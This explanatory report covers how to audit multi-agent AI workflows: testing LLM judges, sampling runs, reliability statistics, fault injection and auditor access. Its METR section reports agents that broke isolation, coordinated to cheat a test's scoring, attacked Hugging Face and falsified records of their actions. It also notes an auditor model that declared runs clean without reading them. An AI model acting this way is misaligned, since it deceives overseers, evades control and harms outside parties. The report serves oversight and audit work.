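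The researchers also report an accuracy of 94%, but this overstates how well the model detects failures, because most of MAST's fourteen failure modes are absent from any one trace. Together with the recall and precision, the 94% implies that the experts marked a failure as present in only about 16% of their decisions. A program that always answered "absent" would find no failures but still be about 84% accurate, with a kappa of 0.

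The labeller's misses and false labels partly cancel out, so its total count of failures would be only about 8% too low. Its counts across many traces are therefore more reliable than its label for any one trace, but an audit finding usually concerns one trace. The test was also small, since all three experts had labelled only 21 traces.

When errors are rare, test cases should be chosen deliberately. Jarmak gives the example of a system where 20 of every 1,000 outputs have a clear defect. A random sample of 100 would contain about two defects, so missing one would change the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. She suggests a set with, for example, 40 routine passes, 40 borderline cases and 40 defects. None of these cases should appear in the judge's prompt, or the test will partly measure copying.

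### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a judge checks 200 claims, of which 10 are wrong. It catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 10% of the sound claims:

- Correct flags: 10 × 0.8 = 8
- False alarms: 190 × 0.1 = 19
- Total flags: 27, of which 8 (30%) are right

The judge also misses two errors. It still saves work, because a person can check the sources of the 27 flagged claims instead of all 200, but an audit report that listed all 27 as errors would be mostly wrong. If 100 of the 200 claims were wrong, the same judge would produce 90 flags, and 80 of them (89%) would be right. Many test sets contain a large share of errors, so they make a judge's flags look more reliable than they would be in a workflow that makes few errors.

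A test without correct runs can be even more misleading. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated customer-support desk and inserted a single fault into correct runs, so that each faulty run had a matching correct one. One judge, Llama 3.1 8B, found 99% of the faults but also flagged all 100 correct runs.

Another judge, Qwen2.5 14B, at first received only the customer's request and the final reply. Four of the six types of fault left the reply unchanged, for example when the agent skipped the eligibility check but refunded the correct amount, so the judge had no way to detect them. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching fault-free runs just as often. When it received the full trace and instructions to check every step, it caught every fault of these four types and flagged none of the fault-free runs.

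The step-by-step check was much worse at catching promises that the agent invented in its reply. Of the four such promises in the test, the judge caught one every time, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs.

The judge raised no false alarms in 100 sound runs, but that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. Mohammadi calculates that if 5% of live runs had a fault, as few as 55% of the judge's flags might be right. The faults were artificial, and both judges are small models that run on a single workstation, so stronger judges may do better. Any judge should still be tested on sound runs as well as faulty ones.

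### How Ma and colleagues tested their auditor

The auditor in this test was GPT-5.6 Sol, with tools for searching the records. It read 100 runs from the simulated workplaces described earlier. The failure that the workplace was designed to produce had occurred in 44 of them. The auditor found all 44, but it also reported problems in 33 of the other 56 runs.

These 33 can't all be counted as false alarms, because the 56 runs were only free of one particular failure. In one of them, the agents kept within the compensation cap but told the customer that a price guarantee was active when the account records showed no such change. The researchers checked four of the additional findings against the records and judged all four to be real problems. GPT-5 mini rated all 37 findings from the 33 runs as supported. But nobody established that any of the 56 runs was free of all problems, so the test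 can't provide a false-alarm rate.

The best evidence comes from a later round, after the researchers had repaired the workplaces. The auditor reported 30 problems besides the targeted failures, and the researchers assessed each one and accepted 28. In the other two, the auditor described an anomaly without showing that it had any material effect. This is encouraging, although the researchers were assessing their own tool.

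The score of 44 out of 44 also has a weakness, because GPT-5.6 Sol had itself judged whether the failure occurred in the discount and confidential-record workplaces, which supplied 20 of the 44 failures. If it missed a misleading email both when judging the run and when auditing it, the run would count as correctly passed.

The auditor had to submit each finding in a fixed format, naming the interaction that failed, the requirement it broke and the steps that proved it, with exact quotations. Ordinary code then checked that the steps existed and the quotations matched. It could confirm this for 80 of the 81 findings, compared with 42 of 87 when the same model wrote free text. The free-text reports also identified all 44 failures, so the format made findings easier to check but didn't help the auditor find more failures. The format may not explain the whole difference in confirmed findings,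 because the free-text auditor had no search tools and couldn't test its citations before submitting them.

A citation may not support the finding even if the cited step exists and the quote is accurate. Suppose an auditor claims that the writer agent in the supplier example ignored the rule about 2026 filings, and correctly quotes the writer's sentence about $48 million from step 3. The code would accept the citation, but the messages recorded at step 3 show that nobody had sent the writer that rule. Somebody still has to read the cited steps and decide whether they prove the claim.

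Among other models using the same format, DeepSeek V4 Pro found all 44 failures and Kimi K2.6 found 41, but Grok 4.20 Reasoning found only 18. Its logs show that it often sent a command to open the records, waited less than a second, and reported that the run was clean before the contents arrived. Yet 97 of its 100 reports were in the correct format. A clean verdict therefore means little unless the auditor's own trace shows that it read the evidence. Each model audited each run only once, so the exact scores could change in a second attempt.

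### Failures that trigger no alarm

*MAESTRO* sorts the failures of several multi-agent systems by what went wrong. About 75% were silent, meaning the run ended normally with a plausible answer that was wrong or incomplete. About 8% were crashes or timeouts, and most of the rest were empty answers. The systems ran on small models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, so the percentages may not apply to stronger ones. But a company that watches only for error messages would probably miss many failures.

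Language models acting as judges can find some silent failures but may disagree about how to classify them. In one study, three judges received the same final responses, correct answers and failure definitions. They often agreed on whether a run had succeeded, but not on the type of failure. When a system apologised and explained that its tools couldn't answer the question, one judge labelled the response an empty answer and another labelled it a factual error.

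The judges also struggled with failures that ordinary software detects easily. In one type of failure, the agents found the correct answer but kept reviewing it until time ran out. A judge that reads only the text may see the correct answer and mark the run as a success. In *OmniStepBench* (2026), a test suite for agents, a second model reviewed the judge's positive scores and rejected 143 that the records didn't support. Often the judge had treated plausible text as proof that the agent had carried out a step. Judges therefore need the tool results and the run's final status as well as the agents' messages.

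Even when a judge notices an error, a company may not act on it. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) examined their company's ordering agent for food and drink brands. In one batch of 100 test conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, while the automatic release check reported no failures. In a larger set of 220, the judge noted suspected bugs in 125 conversations, but none of those conversations failed the release check.

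The score of 0 out of 23 had two causes. The judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it recorded 113 of 114 notes about order confirmations or shopping carts under "brand voice". The release check also didn't use the judge's scores, and failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule. The score therefore measures the company's release process rather than the judge's ability to find errors. Zhang, Wang and Lei didn't compare each note with a confirmed defect, so the judge's detection rate is unknown.

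### Do judges cope with long traces?

Language models seem to do better with narrow questions than with questions about the whole run. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared the majority verdicts of three people on 200 runs by coding agents with the verdicts of model judges such as Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models agreed strongly with the people about file access, damage to the computing environment and excessive use of resources. They agreed less about whether the agent had followed its instructions, which required the judge to track every action through a long log.

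Long inputs can also reduce accuracy in other tasks. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models on questions about documents. When the input grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, median accuracy fell by 10.4 percentage points, although one model didn't get worse. Finding a dropped date in a trace is a similar task, but the loss in accuracy may be different.

A judge can examine a trace in parts. Ma and colleagues' auditor searched the records and opened the steps it needed. When it also had a map of which agents, tools and documents had interacted, it processed 22% fewer tokens and still found all 44 failures. A company can also split the audit into narrow questions, such as whether one handoff kept the date, and use ordinary code to add up the results.

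### Self-preference and shared blind spots

A model used as a judge may favour its own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested judges on medical answers, and every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names didn't reduce the bias, which was slightly smaller when the names were visible. Removing the scoring criteria didn't reduce it either.

Other evidence suggests that researchers have often overestimated self-preference. A judge may choose its own wrong answer simply because the question is hard and it can't tell which answer is right. To test this, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) replaced the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer from another model. Judges often chose that one too. On average, uncertainty about the right answer accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference measured in repeats of four well-known studies.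 The remaining bias may still matter. Both papers tested judges on answers, so they can't show how much a model would favour its own work in a long trace.

Shared errors are probably the greater danger for an audit. If judges tend to miss the same errors, their agreement adds little evidence. Mohammadi found no measurable gain from a majority vote among three answers by the same model.

The evidence is mixed on how much it helps to use a judge from a different developer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer were more likely to make the same errors, and so were models with high accuracy. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which tested models as judges of which answer people prefer, found that judges from different developers shared errors about as much as judges from the same one. Choosing a judge from another developer is a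 sensible precaution, but it doesn't make the judge's errors independent of the agents' errors.

Tests with inserted faults may not reveal a blind spot that the judge shares with the agents. A judge may notice that a programmer deleted a date from a message but misread a table the same way the researcher agent did. The validation set should therefore include errors that people found in the work of the company's own agents.

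### Dividing the work

Code should handle every check it can do exactly. Jarmak argues that using a model for these checks adds cost and variation but no information. An LLM judge can then look for changes in meaning, while people decide what the evidence proves.

| Question about the supplier report | Who should answer it |
|---|---|
| Is the filing from 2026? | Code, using the filing's own date |
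| Did the run finish, and did every tool call succeed? | Code |
| Does each quotation in the audit match the trace? | Code |
| Did the writer change the meaning of the researcher's message? | An LLM judge, with a person to confirm any flag |
| Do the cited steps prove the finding? | A person |
| Should the company withdraw the report? | A person |

*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) used a similar division for customer-service agents. Code compared the agent's actions with a list of expected actions and confirmed more than 89% of the judge's findings of unnecessary or forbidden actions. Code couldn't check findings that an agent had invented a company policy, because that requires understanding the text. People therefore reviewed a random sample of 150 of the judge's assessments, covering this and other types of error, and agreed with 89.3% of them.

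Exact checks need testing as well. Mohammadi added a rule requiring an agent to call its tools in a set order. The rule caught all 50 faults of one type and flagged none of the clean runs that followed the script. But when a real agent did the work, the rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that had passed every other check.

### Sampling the runs that the judge passed

If people review only flagged runs, they will never learn what the judge missed. They also need to review a random sample of the runs it passed, without knowing its verdicts. Mixing passed and flagged runs together helps hide the verdicts.

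The sample can include more of the runs where a mistake would be costly, as long as the company records each run's chance of selection. Suppose a judge reads 1,000 runs, flags 60 and passes 940. People review all 60 flagged runs and confirm errors in 40. They then sample the passed runs:

| Passed runs | Total | Reviewed | Errors found | Estimated missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a payment | 40 | 20 | 2 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
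| Without a payment | 900 | 90 | 1 | 1 × 10 = 10 |

Each payment run in the sample represents two runs, and each of the others represents ten. This gives an estimate of 14 runs with missed errors, so the judge caught about 40 of the 54 runs with errors, or 74%. This figure is rough because one missed error accounts for 10 of the 14 runs.

The company can't assume that the 74% will still apply after it changes an agent. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) explains that each release changes the outputs the judge assesses, so the judge's error rates can change even if the judge stays the same. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same point about moving a judge from one agent to another. It recommends random samples with known chances of selection, though its method hasn't yet been tried on live LLM judges. Jarmak would repeat the validation whenever the domain, scoring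 criteria, response format or model generation changes. If the supplier workflow gets a new writer model, for example, people should label a fresh sample of its reports before the company relies on the judge's verdicts.

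## How many runs does it take to show that a workflow is reliable?

It takes about 300 runs without a failure to show that a workflow is reliable, if "reliable" means that fewer than 1% of runs fail. A single successful run shows very little, because the outputs vary between runs. A workflow that fails in three runs out of ten has a 70% chance of passing its first test.

### From clean runs to a failure rate

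Suppose each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n clean runs in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence, a tester needs so many clean runs that a workflow with a rate of exactly 1% would manage them at most 5% of the time:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The tester therefore needs 299 runs, or 473 if the plan allows one failure. Many researchers instead report the Wilson interval, which gives both a lower and an upper limit. Its upper limit is slightly more conservative here.

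| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate (exact, one-sided 95%) | Upper end of the 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 16.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| 381 | 0.8% | 1.0% |

Twenty clean runs are thus compatible with a workflow that fails about one time in six.

These limits assume independent runs, and repeats of the same task usually aren't independent. Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu (2026), in *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration*, recommend running each of a fixed set of tasks several times with different seeds (the numbers that start a model's random choices). Twenty tasks run 15 times each make 300 runs. But a workflow that misreads one supplier's filing will probably misread it in most of the repeats. If the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.5, the 300 runs give only as much information as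 about 300 / (1 + 14 × 0.5) ≈ 38 independent ones. If none of them fail, the upper limit on the failure rate is then roughly 8% instead of 1%. A tester with a fixed budget should usually add more tasks before adding more repeats.

The same framework's Success@k measure counts a task as solved if any of k runs succeeds. It suits a user who can pick the best of several results, but it makes a workflow look more dependable than it is. With a 90% success rate and independent runs, at least one of three runs succeeds 99.9% of the time, while all three succeed only 73% of the time.

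### Stopping when the results look good

The sample sizes above also assume that the team fixes the number of runs in advance. A team that checks the results after each run and stops as soon as they look good gives an unreliable workflow many chances to pass. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a test that remains valid no matter when the team stops.

The test works like a series of bets against the claim that the workflow's success rate is p₀ or lower. The score starts at 1. After each run, the tester multiplies it by 1 + λ(y − p₀), where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and λ is the size of the bet. If the claim is true, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the workflow passes if its score reaches 20. With p₀ = 0.8 and λ = 0.625, each success multiplies the score by 1.125 and each failure halves it. The workflow then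 needs 26 successes to pass if it never fails, plus about six more for each failure.

In simulations with a true success rate of exactly 80%, at most 4.7% of the sequences passed at any of the six bet sizes tested. A pass is permanent, though. In one check, the software issued a certificate after 14 runs and did not withdraw it through 340 consecutive failures. This is correct for a test of past evidence, but a company also needs an alarm that goes off if the workflow later gets worse.

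### What 20 runs show about a repair

After finding failures in their five simulated workplaces, Ma and colleagues had one agent change each workflow's controls and another review the changes. This took one to four rounds. They then ran each repaired workflow 20 times, with one model and new simulated cases.

| Workplace | Targeted failure | 95% Wilson interval | Other runs with a reported problem |
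|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation cap | 0 of 20 | 0–16% | 9 |
| Outage blamed on a vendor | 0 of 20 | 0–16% | 8 |
| Unapproved discount | 3 of 20 | 5–36% | 12 |
| Confidential records | 0 of 20 | 0–16% | 1 |
| Contract review | 0 of 20 | 0–16% | 0 |

The 3 failures in 100 runs after the repairs are not comparable with the 44 in 100 that the auditor found before them. Ma and colleagues had selected the earlier runs to include a set number of failures, so 44% was not the workflows' failure rate. A better baseline is how often the same model failed in the unrepaired workflow. The two safest models broke the cap in a third of those runs. If the repair had no effect, a model with that failure rate would have about a 1 in 3,300 chance of 20 clean runs, so the cap repair probably helped. In the vendor case, four models made no false accusations even before the repair, so 20 clean runs from one of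 them would not show whether the repair worked.

The acceptance rules also required a repaired workflow to keep at least 95% of its useful work. In the confidential-records workplace, the repaired system passed on the employee's permissions with the question. It answered all 20 questions without revealing restricted data, but 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate as low as 84%. In the contract workplace, the repaired workflow escalated all 20 contracts to a person, but every contract contained the defective clause, so a workflow that escalated everything would have had the same score.

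The auditor's 30 additional findings, mentioned in the previous section, came from the 97 runs without the targeted failure. Of the 28 that Ma and colleagues accepted, 14 were other interaction risks and 14 were operational failures. The repairs didn't necessarily cause these problems, since the auditor had also reported many additional ones beforehand. But fixing one failure doesn't show that the workflow meets its other requirements. In the discount workplace, 12 of the 17 runs that passed the targeted check had another problem.

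### From four agents to one workflow

Testing each agent separately and calculating the workflow's reliability from the results would be cheaper than testing the whole workflow. Suppose each of the four agents in the supplier workflow succeeds 95% of the time, and the report is right only if all four succeed. If their failures are independent, the workflow succeeds 0.95⁴ = 81.5% of the time. Bhardwaj's first paper on behavioural contracts multiplied success rates in this way.

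If nobody knows how the failures are related, the individual rates establish only a range. For m agents with success rates p₁ to pₘ:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₘ)

For the supplier workflow, this gives a success rate between 80% and 95%. The rate is 80% if no two agents fail on the same task, because the four 5% failure rates then add up, and 95% if all four always fail on the same tasks. The range is much wider for weaker agents. If four agents each succeed 75% of the time, the workflow's success rate could be anywhere from 0% to 75%.

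When agents tend to fail on the same tasks, multiplying their individual rates underestimates the reliability of a chain of two agents but overestimates the reliability of an agent with a backup. With two checkers that each miss 5% of errors, 0.25% of errors would get past both if their misses were independent, but 5% would if they always missed the same ones.

### How often agents fail together

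Bhardwaj and colleagues measured this with retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. They scored the results with ordinary code and registered their hypotheses and sample sizes in advance. In the main test, one agent running on Mistral Small 24B handed its work to a second agent. They tried three models for the second agent, with 6,000 tasks per model.

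| Second agent | Tasks where both failed, as a share of those where either failed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 90.0% | 784 |
| Ministral 8B (same company) | 73.6% | 131 |
| Gemma 3 12B (different company) | 79.4% | 107 |

The odds ratio compares the second agent's odds of failing when the first has failed with its odds when the first has succeeded. A value of 1 would mean the agents fail independently. With the same model in both roles, the agents failed on 39% and 37% of the tasks. If those failures were independent, both agents would have failed on 14.6% of the tasks, but both failed on 36.3%. Multiplying their success rates gives a 38% chance that both succeed, but both succeeded on 60% of the tasks.

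Using a different model reduced the association, but whether that model came from a different company made no consistent difference. The overlap is lowest for Ministral 8B partly because it was weaker and often failed alone. The odds ratio is less sensitive to differences in ability, but the researchers chose to emphasise it only after seeing the results.

In a handoff, the second agent may fail because it received bad work. That can't be the whole explanation, because failures also coincided when agents worked on the same task without seeing each other's output. The exact percentages are less likely to apply elsewhere, because the models are mid-sized and the experiment had only one replacement from each company. When the much stronger Grok 4.5 took the first role, both agents failed in 33 (29%) of the 113 tasks where at least one did. The failures were still far from independent, but an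 auditor can't assume the 90% figure holds for every workflow.

### A lower limit without assuming independence

Bhardwaj and colleagues also calculate the lowest success rate that the test data allow for the whole system:

1. Count how often each agent, each pair and each group of three succeeded on the same tasks.
2. Put a confidence interval around each of these shares, wide enough that all the intervals hold together with 95% confidence.
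3. Of all the ways in which successes and failures could combine, find the one that fits every interval and makes it rarest for all the agents to succeed.

Four agents have 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns of success and failure. A computer finds the lowest possible probability that all four succeed, given that the probabilities of the 16 patterns must add up to 1 and fit the intervals. In 717 tasks with four copies of one model, this lower limit was 24.6% using single agents and pairs, and 41.2% after adding groups of three. All four succeeded on 53.3% of the tasks.

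Knowing how often each pair of agents succeeds together isn't enough to determine how often all of them do. Suppose three agents each succeed 60% of the time and every pair succeeds together 46.5% of the time. All three could then succeed together anywhere from 33.0% to 46.5% of the time. The Gaussian copula, a standard statistical model, would estimate 39.2% by making an assumption about how the agents' successes are related. In a simulation where the true rate was 33.0%, the model's lower limit was above the true rate in 64% of trials with 250 tasks and in 99% of trials with 2,000. The error became more common because the additional data narrowed the model's range around the wrong estimate.

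An auditor who has all four agents' results for the same tasks doesn't need this calculation. Counting the tasks on which all four succeeded gives a lower limit of about 50% here, well above 41.2%. The calculation helps when the company has tested the agents only in smaller groups.

It also assumes that the tasks are independent. The researchers found little sign that failures clustered in the order the tasks ran. When they assumed more clustering than they had measured, the limit fell only from 41.2% to 38.5%. But the experiment took about four hours on one day, so it can't show how results vary from week to week. Ordinary code combined the agents' answers, so the results don't cover a language-model orchestrator, which may share the agents' weaknesses. The calculation also doubles in size with each additional agent, so it would be impractical for a workflow with 50 stages.

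### Causing faults on purpose

A workflow may complete hundreds of ordinary runs without the search service ever being down. Paduraru and colleagues therefore propose fault injection, in which the test software deliberately delays a tool's answer, removes part of it, replaces it with an outdated one, or alters the agents' shared memory. They count a fault as contained if the workflow detects it within a set number of steps, responds within a set number of steps after that, and still produces an output that meets its contracts.

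In the supplier workflow, the tester could make the search for the 2026 filing time out, as in the earlier example, and check whether the researcher agent records the lookup error or falls back on the 2024 filing. Each type of fault needs its own count, because agents that contain 20 timeouts may still mishandle an outdated document.

A stress test looks for the smallest disturbance that breaks a rule. Each change is scored by how much text it alters, how many faults it adds and how severe they are, and the search has to stay within a set limit. For example, the software might reword the buyer's rule, then add an irrelevant 2024 filing to the search results, then do both. A failure found this way is a real weakness, but the tester can't include it in a failure rate, because the changes were chosen to cause failures. If the search finds no failures, it may have missed some.

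For each failure, the software saves the seed, the tool results, the retrieved documents and the injected faults, so developers can replay the run after a repair. If the replay also reuses the model's saved replies, it tests only the surrounding software. To test a new model or prompt, developers have to generate new replies, preferably several times.

Paduraru and colleagues describe a method but report no experiments, so it is unknown how many failures it would find in practice. *MAS-Lab* (Augé, Grassi and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar approach from Cisco, with software that can inject faults and replay traces without changing the agents' logic. Its example is a trip planner whose tools always return the same timetables and fares, so a tester can attribute differences between runs to the agents.

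### When a change calls for new runs

Bhardwaj and colleagues limit a certificate to the tasks, model versions and layout in the test, so a model upgrade invalidates it. A new prompt should invalidate it too. Augé and colleagues warn that small changes to how agents work together often have unpredictable consequences, which fits Anthropic's experience with its lead agent and subagents.

| Change | What to test again |
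|---|---|
| A new model or model version for any agent | The whole workflow, with the full number of runs |
| New instructions for one agent | The whole workflow, because later agents may receive different messages |
| A new tool or permission | The whole workflow, and faults in that tool |
| A new kind of task | A fresh sample of those tasks |
| A corrected rule in ordinary code | Saved runs first, then new runs if the rule can send work back to an agent |

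A provider may change which model a name refers to, so the company should also check the model version in its traces before it combines old and new runs.

Paduraru and colleagues measure the effect of a change by its regression rate, the share of previously passed tasks that the new version fails. But regressions can also happen by chance. A workflow that fails at random in 10% of runs will fail about 10% of the tasks it passed last time, even if nothing has changed. The tester should therefore rerun the old version too and compare the two rates.

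Few companies can afford 299 runs after every prompt change, but a smaller test can still catch a bad change. If the failure rate has risen to 10%, 20 runs have an 88% chance of including at least one failure. If it has risen to 5%, the chance is 64%. If all 20 runs succeed, the company may reasonably decide to use the new prompt, but it can't claim that the failure rate is below 1%.

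## How much access does an outside auditor need?

The access an outside auditor needs depends on the question. To decide whether the supplier report broke the buyer's rule, they need only the report, the rule and the filing behind the figure. To find out where the date disappeared, they need the full trace. To test a repair, they need a copy of the workflow that they can run.

### What each level of access can show

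| Access | What the auditor receives | Questions it can answer | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final outputs | Finished reports, replies and actions, and the rules for them | Does this output break a rule? Do the sources support it? | Which agent made the mistake |
| Full traces | Every agent's inputs, outputs, tool calls and permissions | Where did information change or disappear? Did an agent exceed its authority? | Whether a different step would have changed the result |
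| Replay and testing | A working copy to run, alter and disturb | How often does the workflow fail? Did a suspected step matter? | What happens in conditions that nobody tested |
| Prompts, code, model internals and staff | All instructions and programs, the model's weights and activations, and interviews | Does the workflow have rules or routes that no sampled run used? What did the company know? | Anything that nobody recorded or remembers |

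If a workflow takes actions, the final outputs have to include those actions, such as the payments in the case of the $40 compensation cap.

The levels don't have to come in this order. A company may let an auditor send hundreds of requests to its workflow but see only the answers. Suppose an auditor orders 300 supplier reports this way and finds an outdated figure in 12 of them. The estimated failure rate is 4%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 7%, which may be all a buyer needs. But the auditor can't tell the developer whether the researcher agent opened the wrong filings or the writer agent mixed up two years. Incomplete traces cause a similar problem, as Chen and colleagues found when they removed the agents' inputs from TraceElephant.

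An auditor can answer most questions about an ordinary workflow without the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text). For example, the trace is enough to establish that the planner agent never sent the rule to the writer. Internals matter more for questions about the model itself, such as whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test.

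### Is black-box access enough?

An auditor with black-box access can only send a system inputs and see its outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues against relying on this alone, and later proposals build on its argument. The paper compares black-box access with two other kinds. White-box access covers the model's weights, activations and gradients. It lets auditors search for failures more efficiently, study how the model reaches an answer, and retrain it to test for hidden abilities. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about the system, such as its code, documentation, training data and internal test results. It helps auditors choose better tests because they can start from weaknesses the developer already knows about.

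*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. This access works for any type of model, carries fewer risks than deeper access, and lets an auditor test the system on new inputs instead of relying on past records. The results also show how the system behaves, whereas documents may only show how the company intended it to behave.

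The two positions are compatible, since a minimum level of access may not be enough. But the argument for black-box testing is somewhat weaker for multi-agent workflows than for single models, because a workflow's answer can depend on its shared memory, the documents available that day and what other agents are doing. A test may therefore not reproduce the conditions of the run that went wrong.

Casper and colleagues also conclude that auditors should disclose what access they had, because readers need this to interpret the results. A finding of no violations is much weaker evidence if the auditor saw 50 reports chosen by the company than if they drew 50 full traces at random.

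### Linking access to assurance

Later proposals connect the depth of access to the strength of the auditor's conclusion. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) uses the distinction between limited and reasonable assurance from ordinary auditing. Limited assurance means roughly that the auditor found no sign of a problem. Reasonable assurance requires more evidence because the auditor states that the company met the requirement. Below a minimum level of access, an auditor can offer only limited assurance.

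The paper sorts the information an auditor needs into four categories: structural, procedural, operational and technical. Structural information, such as who is responsible for what, carries little security risk, but auditors can't plan an audit without it. If the company restricts information about how it works in practice, the auditor can judge only what its policies are meant to do, not whether they are effective. Technical information carries the highest security risk, but without it the auditor can't offer any assurance about the model itself.

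*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four assurance levels for outside audits of leading AI companies. The lowest is a time-limited audit of a system, and the highest is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Higher levels will probably require access to weights and activations or permission to modify the model. Auditors should also see incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes and records of decisions.

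Both proposals concern developers of the most advanced models, but the distinction also applies to a workflow. An auditor with 50 traces from the supplier workflow could offer limited assurance, reporting that they found no figures from the wrong year. For reasonable assurance about the whole of 2026, they would also need a complete list of that year's runs, so that they could choose the sample themselves and check that no runs were missing. Having that list may matter more than having access to the model.

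### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a shared message board. OpenAI then invited outsiders to examine the agents' behaviour. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

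In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. These covered the models and instructions involved, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any collaboration or concealment, and whether the test itself had contributed. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

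The investigators planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data.

| Evidence | Amount | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Message board | 1.2 million entries, which formed over 70,000 messages and files | Entries that followed the agents' naming convention for messages |
| First set of transcripts | About 285 | A search for signs of the intrusion |
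| Second set of transcripts | 1,196, some of them also in the first set | A search for contact with the main message board |
| Staff | Nine researchers | Conversations at METR's request |

Transcripts selected for signs of the intrusion will come largely from agents that took part, so they can't show what share of all the agents did. The second set also included transcripts from agents that had used the board without joining the attack, so the investigators could estimate that about 700 of the 1,200 agents took part.

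They also tested whether the transcripts were complete by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but many transcripts had gaps, so the data contained only a bit over 90% of that activity. These figures are rough, because a sample of 100 gives a margin of error of about six percentage points around 90%. Any auditor who receives messages and traces from separate systems could use the same test.

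Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far too long for three people to read. The investigators had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol search and summarise them, then checked a selection by hand. These agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis and made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data for a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, and one failed to make clear that an action was malicious. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators.

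METR concluded that the agents had organised large joint projects, mostly to get a passing score by cheating. The test's designers had accidentally given many of them tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of one of these projects, and the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scoring worked rather than to steal the answers. One coordinating agent had assigned work, directly or through others, to 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents. An auditor could hardly have found this chain of delegation by reading each agent's transcript separately.

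The investigators couldn't rule out a small contribution from other models, and they don't know why so many agents stopped early on 12 July. They found no case of an agent deleting messages or editing its transcript afterwards, but couldn't rule this out either. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their actions. All the cases METR found were small experiments, but more skilful falsification might have left no sign.

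The investigators also couldn't run the main model, an internal research model that OpenAI had withdrawn after the incident. They could read the reasons the agents gave in writing, but they couldn't replay a decision with a different instruction to test whether the stated reason had affected it. Their findings about the scale of the collaboration, which are supported by thousands of messages and actions, are therefore stronger than their findings about motive.

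METR could publish the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. The private report contained over 100 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public report to thirty. METR kept the right to say whether important information was missing. It states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond the omissions noted in the report, such as information about how the research model was trained and used.

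### When a workflow crosses companies

METR had the transcripts because one company ran all the agents, but the message-board data did not include the files some agents exchanged through outside services. Hugging Face had its own records of the attack, and its account of when it cut off the agents agreed with OpenAI's transcripts, which is better evidence than either company's records alone.

Records are usually missing when a workflow crosses companies. In the supplier example, the buyer might run only the planner and the checker, while a data company runs the researcher and an agency runs the writer.

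| Company | What its records contain | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | The rule, the planner's messages, the final draft and the checker's approval | Which filing the researcher opened |
| Data company | The request, the researcher's searches and its reply | What the writer did with the reply |
| Agency | The reply as it arrived, the writer's instructions and the draft | Whether the buyer had a rule about dates |

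The companies that supply the models may hold further records, such as which model version answered a request.

If the data company's log contains "$48 million (2024 filing)" and the agency's log contains only "$48 million", a program between the companies may have removed the date, or one of the logs may be wrong. The auditor needs access to both logs to notice the difference.

The companies can prepare for this before the first run:

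1. The buyer gives each run an identifier, and every company attaches it to its records.
2. The sender and the receiver of each message both save a fingerprint of the text.
3. Their contracts name an auditor who may see the records, and set a minimum time for keeping them.
4. After a complaint, the auditor compares the fingerprints and asks for the text of any messages that don't match, as well as the records needed for the question at hand.

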